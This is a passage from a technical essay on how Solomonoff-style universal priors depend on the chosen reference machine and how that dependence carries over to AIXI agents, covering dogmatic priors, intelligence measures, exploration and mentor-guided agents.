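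The probability of a string s is then the total share of the machines that print s when they receive no further input. Müller shows that, if the set has certain symmetries, this probability equals his original goal, a weighted average over machines. Averaging removes some quirks of individual machines. A single machine might strongly favour 10111 or 01000, but the two strings have the same probability if, for every machine, the set also contains one that prints the same output with each bit inverted.

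However, someone has to choose u and U, and other choices give other probabilities. The walk keeps returning to U only because we designed every machine to reset to it. The reset also prevents the machines from passing on any program that contains u, so they can imitate only machines that reset in the same way.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second argument shows that no set of this kind can be the uniquely natural one. Let σ be a computable one-to-one mapping of the set of all strings onto itself. We apply σ to the output of every machine, so that a machine that printed x now prints σ(x). If A imitated B after reading a prefix i, the relabelled A imitates the relabelled B after reading the same prefix. The interpreter constants and the probabilities of each step in the walk therefore stay the same. If the original set has a stationary distribution, the relabelled set has a matching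 one, which gives σ(x) the probability that x had.

Suppose σ swaps U_bad's million-bit string s with the one-bit string 0 and leaves all other strings unchanged. If the original machines give 0 a probability of 1/10, the relabelled machines give s a probability of 1/10. The relabelling doesn't change which machines imitate which, or how many extra bits each imitation takes.

Relabelling also gives a shorter proof that the full walk has no stationary distribution. The set of all universal machines stays the same under every relabelling, so a stationary distribution would make all strings equally probable. Their shared probability can't be positive, because there are infinitely many strings. It can't be zero either, because a stationary distribution would give every machine a positive probability, including the machines that print any given string when they receive no more input.

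Müller interprets relabelling as renaming the objects that the strings describe. For example, a physicist who wants to know the complexity of a gas's state has to encode that state as a string. She could list the particles' positions or their velocities first, or use a different number format. A computable relabelling converts any of these encodings into any other. So even if everyone used the same machine, the complexity of the gas would depend on the encoding. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the constant must fail.

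His argument seems decisive against any principle that uses only facts about which machines imitate which. It may not cover principles based on something else, such as how hard a machine is to build from physical parts, since relabelling does not preserve that. The relabellings also differ greatly in the length of the programs that carry them out. A short program can exchange positions and velocities, but a program that exchanges s and 0 has to contain s. We could allow only relabellings with short programs, but we would first have to choose a machine on which to measure program length.

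### Short interpreters in both directions

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest agreeing on a reference machine and calling another machine natural if the reference machine has a short interpreter for it. They reason that a machine with a built-in bias towards a complex string could not have a short interpreter, so U_bad fails this test if U_nice is the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also consider requiring the reverse, that the machine can imitate the reference machine, U_nice, after a short prefix. This excludes some machines that pass the first test. For example, suppose a machine prints zeros forever unless its input starts with a million ones, after which it behaves like U_nice. U_nice can imitate this machine after reading a short description, but the machine needs a million-bit prefix to imitate U_nice.

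Together, the two requirements give a single constant that covers every pair of admitted machines, which the invariance theorem does not. Suppose every admitted machine can imitate the reference machine within 500 bits, and the reference machine can imitate each of them within 500 bits. By the chain inequality, any two admitted machines can then imitate each other within 1,000 bits.

But 1,000 bits still allow large differences on short strings. The machine built around a ten-bit string, from an earlier section, would probably pass, with an interpreter of a few hundred bits in one direction and one bit in the other. Leike and Hutter also construct a machine that makes a decision-maker follow a fixed rule of behaviour unless its prospects under that rule fall below a threshold ε. This machine needs at most about log₂(1/ε) bits to imitate the reference machine, or about ten bits if ε is 1/1,000.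 In the other direction, the bound depends mainly on how long the programs for the rule and for ε are. If the rule is simple, both interpreters can be short, so the test may admit a machine that nobody would want to use.

Leike and Hutter's main objection is that the test just moves the choice to the reference machine. If we took U_bad as the reference, U_bad and its close relatives would count as natural, and U_nice would fail. The same objection applies to any reference machine, because machines with short interpreters for each other still have them after we relabel all their outputs in the same way.

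### Averaging over every machine

Someone who can't decide between machines might try to give every universal machine some weight and average their priors. As mentioned earlier, this leads back to the class of priors we started with. Young proved that every such average is a universal mixture, and that every universal mixture is such an average. (Both statements leave aside the empty string.)

To prove the first half, take any universal mixture ξ with positive weight in the average. Since ξ is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, we can replace it with that sum. Every such semimeasure then has positive weight in the average, so the average is a universal mixture by definition.

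For the second half, let ξ be any universal mixture and let A be any average over all of them. A is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it has some positive weight in ξ. We take out a smaller amount, δ, of A and rescale what remains. The result,

ξ′ = (ξ − δA)/(1 − δ),

is still a universal mixture, because every semimeasure keeps a positive weight. Rearranging gives

ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δA.

The right-hand side is an average over all universal mixtures, because ξ′ is one of the mixtures we are averaging over and A gives all of them positive weight. It equals ξ, the mixture we started with.

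Averaging therefore doesn't exclude any prior. A prior that gives a peculiar million-bit string a probability above 1/2 is also an average over all machines, with weights that favour machines like U_bad. Choosing the weights by a rule such as 2^(−c(U,V)) for machine V still depends on the reference machine U. Averaging over reference machines doesn't remove this dependence, because the same theorem applies again. Young acknowledges that his method depends on the weights over machines just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

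He suggests that his theorem partly answers Hutter's question about natural machines. Unrestricted weights over machines give back the whole class of priors, so the definition of any smaller class with properties especially useful for induction must restrict those weights.

Averaging becomes more useful when the data consist of many separate sequences. Young multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it assigns to each sequence seen so far. If two machines start with equal weights and one assigns each of 100 sequences twice the probability that the other does, it ends up with 2^100 times the other's weight. The updated average is again the prior of some universal machine, up to an overall factor, so Young describes learning from the sequences as updating the machine. The data can therefore correct a poor initial choice, but the number of sequences needed depends on the initial weights.

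### Agreeing on a machine

Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing the machine by convention. They suggest a minimal universal machine U as a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because it stands out to all of them. People would still write programs in whatever language they prefer. U has an extra input tape, called an oracle, that holds all the information a person already has, including interpreters for other languages.

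This can make the effective constant much smaller. If LambdaLisp's 163,654 bits are already on the oracle tape, a program for U can leave them out. It needs only a general routine for finding and running stored interpreters, and the number of the right one. In the code that Ebtekar and colleagues use, the number takes three bits for the third interpreter on the tape and 13 bits for the hundredth. They argue that the choice of U then matters little, as long as a few such routines are short on it.

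Storing every possible interpreter wouldn't eliminate the constant. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this to Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book of 410 pages. Directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself, unless the librarians had put that book in a special place. Similarly, a small number can identify an interpreter only if someone has already chosen a few to store near the start of the tape.

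The proposal therefore moves most of the choice from the machine to the tape. Ebtekar and colleagues note that if the information on the tape is finite, we can build it into U to get another universal machine, V, which needs no oracle. Two people who use U with different finite tapes are then in effect using different machines. Sharing U makes it easier to see where and why their predictions differ, but it doesn't determine who is right.

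### The machine as prior knowledge

Solomonoff eventually stopped looking for a natural machine. He wrote late in his career that he had long considered the prior's dependence on the machine a serious flaw and had searched for an objective alternative. When he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it. People who make predictions usually know something before they see the data, and he came to regard the choice of machine as the way to include that knowledge.

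Suppose a forecaster has a million bits of old weather records that no short program can reproduce. Her machine could have these records built in, as V has the contents of the tape, so that programs can refer to them using only a few bits. An ordinary machine would need about a million bits to imitate hers, so her machine would fail any test that requires short interpreters, just as U_bad does. The length of an interpreter can't show whether the information built into a machine is knowledge or an arbitrary bias.

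Building records into the machine also affects predictions differently from treating them as earlier data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a record of n zeros. If the zeros are the first n bits of the data, the probability that the next bit is 1 tends to zero as n grows. If they are built into the machine and prediction starts afresh, the probability of a 1 never falls below a fixed positive number, however long the record is, because some fixed prefix makes the machine print a 1 whatever the record contains. If that prefix has 20 bits, the probability is at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

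When the data come in separate episodes, such as successive years of weather, a predictor can start afresh each year with all earlier years built in, or treat everything as one long sequence. The first method limits the excess log loss in each year, but its limit on the total is the yearly limit multiplied by the number of years, so the second method gives a better guarantee for the total.

Solomonoff's view is convincing for people who already have knowledge, but it gives no way to choose a machine before we know anything. Ebtekar and colleagues show that success on earlier problems can't settle the choice either. Suppose the answer to each problem is one of a thousand functions, and we have seen the first fifty answers. Among all the sequences of answers that fit what we have seen, each function comes next equally often. The earlier answers favour one function over another only if we already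 give some sequences more weight. Our first machine would have to supply those weights, so we can't choose it by learning from experience.

### Predictions that hold on every machine

Another way to do without a natural machine is to make no claims that depend on the choice of machine. *Realism about the external world* records a debate between the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and Müller, who defends a theory called Algorithmic Idealism. The theory holds that a person at a given moment is fundamentally a pattern, and its simplest version represents that pattern as a string of bits. A normalised universal prior gives the chances for the next bit. Only statements that hold for every universal machine count as predictions of the theory.

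For example, the theory predicts that the probability of another 1 after n ones approaches 1 as n grows, but not that it is above 0.99 after a thousand ones, since some universal machine makes it about 0.3. In the paper, the machine must also stay the same as the string grows. Otherwise, we could choose a new machine for each n and keep the probability at 0.3 forever.

The paper argues that universal priors agree unusually well, and compares them with two slightly different coins. If one coin is fair and the other lands heads with probability 0.51, the second is about 400 million times as likely to give a run of a thousand heads, and this ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. But the ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors assign to the same sequence stays bounded, however long the sequence is.

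Müller's theory also turns the ambiguity of relabelling into a requirement. Its predictions must stay the same if we encode a person's states differently, as long as the new encoding preserves which states can follow which. Inverting every bit is one such change. The paper compares this to general relativity, where physicists can describe the same events in different coordinates. (Flipping only the bits after the thousandth, which exchanges green and grue, is also allowed.)

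The constants have no upper limit, so no string length counts as "long" for every pair of machines. In response, the paper compares the situation to quantum field theory, where physicists often successfully use approximations that hold when some quantity is small, without defining "small" exactly.

This comparison may not be enough for Müller's use of the theory. He applies it to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that random fluctuations assemble for a moment, complete with false memories. In some cosmological models, these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Müller argues that a person should still expect ordinary experiences next, because these continue the person's present state in a more compressible way. But this claim concerns one particular string, and for any such string some universal machine makes the Boltzmann brain's experiences far more probable. His conclusion therefore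 seems to depend on excluding machines of that kind, which he had hoped the random walk would do.

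## Does the guarantee carry over from predicting to acting?

A predictor that uses a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions has no comparable guarantee.

Their example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives each sequence of percepts e a probability ν(e‖a) that depends on the agent's actions a. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a universal mixture of all lower semicomputable environments:

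ξ(e‖a) = w₁ν₁(e‖a) + w₂ν₂(e‖a) + …

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Its *value* is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that other agents may get more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward under the same prior. A different machine gives a different ξ, and so a different AIXI.

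### What dominance guarantees about rewards

The interpreter argument still works for machines that read the agent's actions from a second tape, so ξ_U(e‖a) is at least 2^(−c(U,V)) ξ_V(e‖a). Since rewards are never negative, every policy's value on U is at least 2^(−c(U,V)) times its value on V. If we build AIXI on V and evaluate it on U, we can apply this bound once in each direction. AIXI's value is then at least

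2^(−c(U,V)−c(V,U))

times the best possible value on U. With constants of 12 and 20 bits and a best possible value of 0.9, the guaranteed value is about 0.0000000002.

In log loss, the same kind of factor becomes a fixed number of bits, so its average per observation tends to zero. For an agent, the factor applies to the reward itself, so its effect doesn't average out over time.

### The results an agent never sees

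A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. Someone who expects emerald number 1,001 to be blue will find out whether they were right when it arrives. But an agent sees only the result of the action it takes. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. The left one gives an average reward of 0.4, and the agent is almost sure that pulling the right one would end all rewards. It will keep pulling the left lever, so it will never learn whether its belief about the other lever was correct.

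The agent's predictions about the left lever will still become accurate. Leike (2016) derives this from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Whatever policy the agent follows, its mixture dominates the true environment combined with that policy, so its estimate of the policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. This holds for every universal prior, but only for the policy the agent actually follows.

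### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter constructed two universal priors that exploit this limitation. The first is for an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. They take an ordinary universal machine U and define a machine U′ that first reads m bits and then runs U on the rest of its input. If the k-th of those bits is 1, U′ flips the agent's k-th action before passing it to U.

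When coin flips supply the input, U receives random actions whatever the agent does. For example, if an environment gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0, both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. The same happens in every environment in the mixture, so all policies have equal value. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

U′ is universal, because a prefix of m zeros makes it imitate U. But for an agent with a lifetime of a million steps, this prefix is a million bits long. The construction also has to fit the lifetime, because if the agent cared about later steps as well, its actions in those steps would make a difference again.

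### The dogmatic prior

The second construction works for unlimited lifetimes and needs a much shorter prefix. We choose any computable policy π and a small number ε. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it a reward of 0 from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The *dogmatic prior* is

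ξ′ = (1/2)ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The two weights add up to less than 1, which is fine for a semimeasure. ξ′ is also a universal mixture, because ξ has positive weight in it. If ε is 0.001, ν has a thousand times the weight of ξ, and so 1,000/1,001 of the total weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ agree on the probability of every percept, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favor of ν however much the agent observes. The agent could refute ν by departing from π once and receiving a positive reward. But departing brings nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 1/1,001. Continuing has the value that ξ gives to π, because ν and ξ agree there. As long as this value is above 0.001, the agent continues. It will keep following a policy that earns 0.01 per step, even if another action would earn 1 at every step.

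ξ′ and ξ also make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π, so checking the agent's forecasts can't reveal the problem. The observation that distinguishes green from grue eventually arrives on its own, but here the agent has to choose to make the deciding observation, and under its prior, the best choice is not to.

Because discounting makes distant rewards negligible, AIXI only has to follow a computable policy π for a limited time to achieve nearly the same value. Only finitely many histories have that length, so we can choose an ε smaller than the value of π after each of them. A suitable universal prior therefore makes AIXI perform almost exactly like any given computable policy in every environment.

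### How many bits a bad prior takes

The table gives upper bounds on the interpreter constants between an ordinary machine U and the machines that define these priors. The third row comes from Leike's thesis.

| Prior | For U to imitate the bad machine | For the bad machine to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m bits |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε bits, rounded up |
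| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 bits |

If ε is 0.001, the table's entry for the dogmatic prior is the ten bits mentioned in the previous section. The formula for ξ′ above gives ξ a weight of ε/2, which corresponds to 11 bits. Leike later changed the construction so that the weight is exactly ε, which matches the table.

Under the log-loss bound, a predictor that switched from U to the dogmatic machine would incur at most 10 or 11 extra bits of loss in total, over any amount of data. But an agent that made the same switch could lose almost all the reward available to it, at every step. Short interpreters in both directions, which exist when π is simple, don't prevent this.

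The Gödel prior, an even more extreme case, affects AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that runs a program only if it can prove that the program never overestimates the value of its own policy. Leike modifies U so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. If the modified machine found one, every program would output a value of 2 for its policy, although no policy can have a value above 1. Assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine behaves exactly like U. But Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't use it to rule out overestimates for any program, and therefore has no programs to run.

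Since the two machines behave identically, their priors are the same and the true constant is 0 in both directions. The failure comes from the machine's description, and no condition on interpreter lengths could exclude it. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and shows that simpler approximations to AIXI avoid the problem.

### Intelligence scores

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its rewards across all computable environments, with weight 2^(−K) for an environment of complexity K. In the discounted version that Leike and Hutter use, the score is the value of the agent's policy under ξ. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if the score and the agent use the same machine.

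If AIXI and the score use different machines, AIXI can get almost any score. Let a₁ be AIXI's first action, and consider an environment that gives reward 0 forever after a₁ and 1 forever after any other first action. A universal prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999. If we calculate the score with that prior, AIXI gets at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently gets at least 0.999. If we instead fix the score's prior and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a sufficiently bad policy, AIXI's score comes as close as we like to the lowest possible. And if we use a dogmatic prior to calculate the score, an agent that does nothing can come close to the maximum. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the general point that, with a suitable reference machine, any agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in one environment of our choice.

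Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, even though the weights of environments are invariant up to a constant factor. They suggested limiting the machine's number of states and symbols, and reported that natural choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of some simple agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that samples random programs from one simple machine. Minor modifications to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is mildly encouraging, but the test's designers called it only one data point, and small changes to one machine are weak evidence about very different ones.

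*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) gives the score's dependence on the machine as one reason to look for other ways to compare agents. Another is that the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex. But *From AGI to ASI* still presents the measure as a formal definition of machine intelligence.

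One standard of optimality, *Pareto optimality*, doesn't depend on the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy does. For any policy and any supposed improvement on it, some environment leads both to the point where they first choose differently, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's choice and 0 forever for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it isn't an improvement.

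### When a Bayesian agent still succeeds

An agent that cares only about its next reward can overcome the dogmatic prior. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and that its prior leads it to expect punishment for any departure from a rule that gets only every third bit right. If the agent cares about later rewards, it will follow the rule and do worse than random guessing. But Hutter had shown that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if only the next reward counts. Such an agent learns where the rule is wrong and expects almost no reward for following it there. It therefore has little to lose by choosing the other bit, and one correct guess disproves the expected punishment.

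Agents that look further ahead can succeed if the prior covers only environments where they can recover from mistakes. Leike describes a case with finitely many states, in which the agent can always return to a state it has left. If the agent also plans further ahead as time passes, exploring everything takes up a vanishing share of the time it cares about, and it learns to act optimally. This result doesn't apply to a universal prior, which isn't limited to such environments.

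Finding a natural machine would not solve the problem either. Laurent Orseau proved that an agent of AIXI's kind fails to learn optimal behaviour in some computable environments, whatever positive weights its prior uses. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while trying the other leads to a long run of zero rewards. If the agent kept trying the second action, it would come to predict those low rewards accurately. But it also gives a fixed minimum weight to the true environment, where it could get 1/2 per step, so its best expected reward can't be that low. It must therefore stop trying the second action at some point. Another environment may look the same until then and later begin to give a reward of 1 for the second action after the run of zeros, but the agent never discovers the change. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", since the agent settles for a strategy that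 seems good enough to make further exploration a waste.

### Adding exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. If it doesn't look ahead too far, its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used.

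Thompson sampling (1933) draws one environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proved that its expected shortfall also tends to zero. With the dogmatic prior above, about one draw in a thousand comes from the ordinary mixture ξ. Eventually such a draw leads the agent to depart from π, and a positive reward then refutes the threat. The ten-bit constant therefore delays the agent by about a thousand draws, whereas it could make AIXI lose almost all the available reward.

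*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives a stronger result for an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead, its shortfall tends to zero with probability 1, not just on average.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) analysed an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random. They proved that its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen tolerance if its prior gives positive weight to the true distribution of its own future rewards, but their theorem does not bound how long this takes. The random exploration can be extremely slow. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step,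 the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.0001. With two actions, the chance that random moves alone carry out a particular ten-step plan is then about 10^(−43) per attempt.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Dogmatic beliefs can trap these agents too, and safe exploration remains an open problem for them.

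### Why exploration is dangerous

The threat in a dogmatic prior might be true. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, while in another the doors are the other way round. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by opening a door, and then it can't switch. Leike points out that an agent that opens the wrong door still meets the guarantees for exploring agents. These guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, and in a trap all actions are equally bad, so any action is optimal. An agent that must learn to act optimally in every environment has to test the traps as well, in case they lead to something valuable. Thompson sampling's average reward per step also approaches what the best policy would have earned from the start, but only if the environment always allows recovery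 from mistakes.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) made the danger precise in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent never gets into a position where it can earn almost the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, an agent that learns to act optimally in every computable environment must keep trying everything. If it keeps getting recognisable opportunities to do something that might destroy it, it will eventually be destroyed. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, its chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.00004. Otherwise, such opportunities must stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because capable agents in the real world normally have the means to destroy themselves.

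They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from letting the mentor act, the more often it asks the mentor to do so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, but the agent can achieve it without testing every trap, and the mentor supplies some of the knowledge that a good prior would otherwise have to provide.

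*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also relies on mentors, who can know good strategies that an agent would miss if it only maximised reward under its prior. In one version, the agent's hypotheses include a "hell" in which every later reward is a large negative number. The dogmatic prior is so harmful because it makes an agent avoid a disaster it has never tested, but here that avoidance is a deliberate safety measure.
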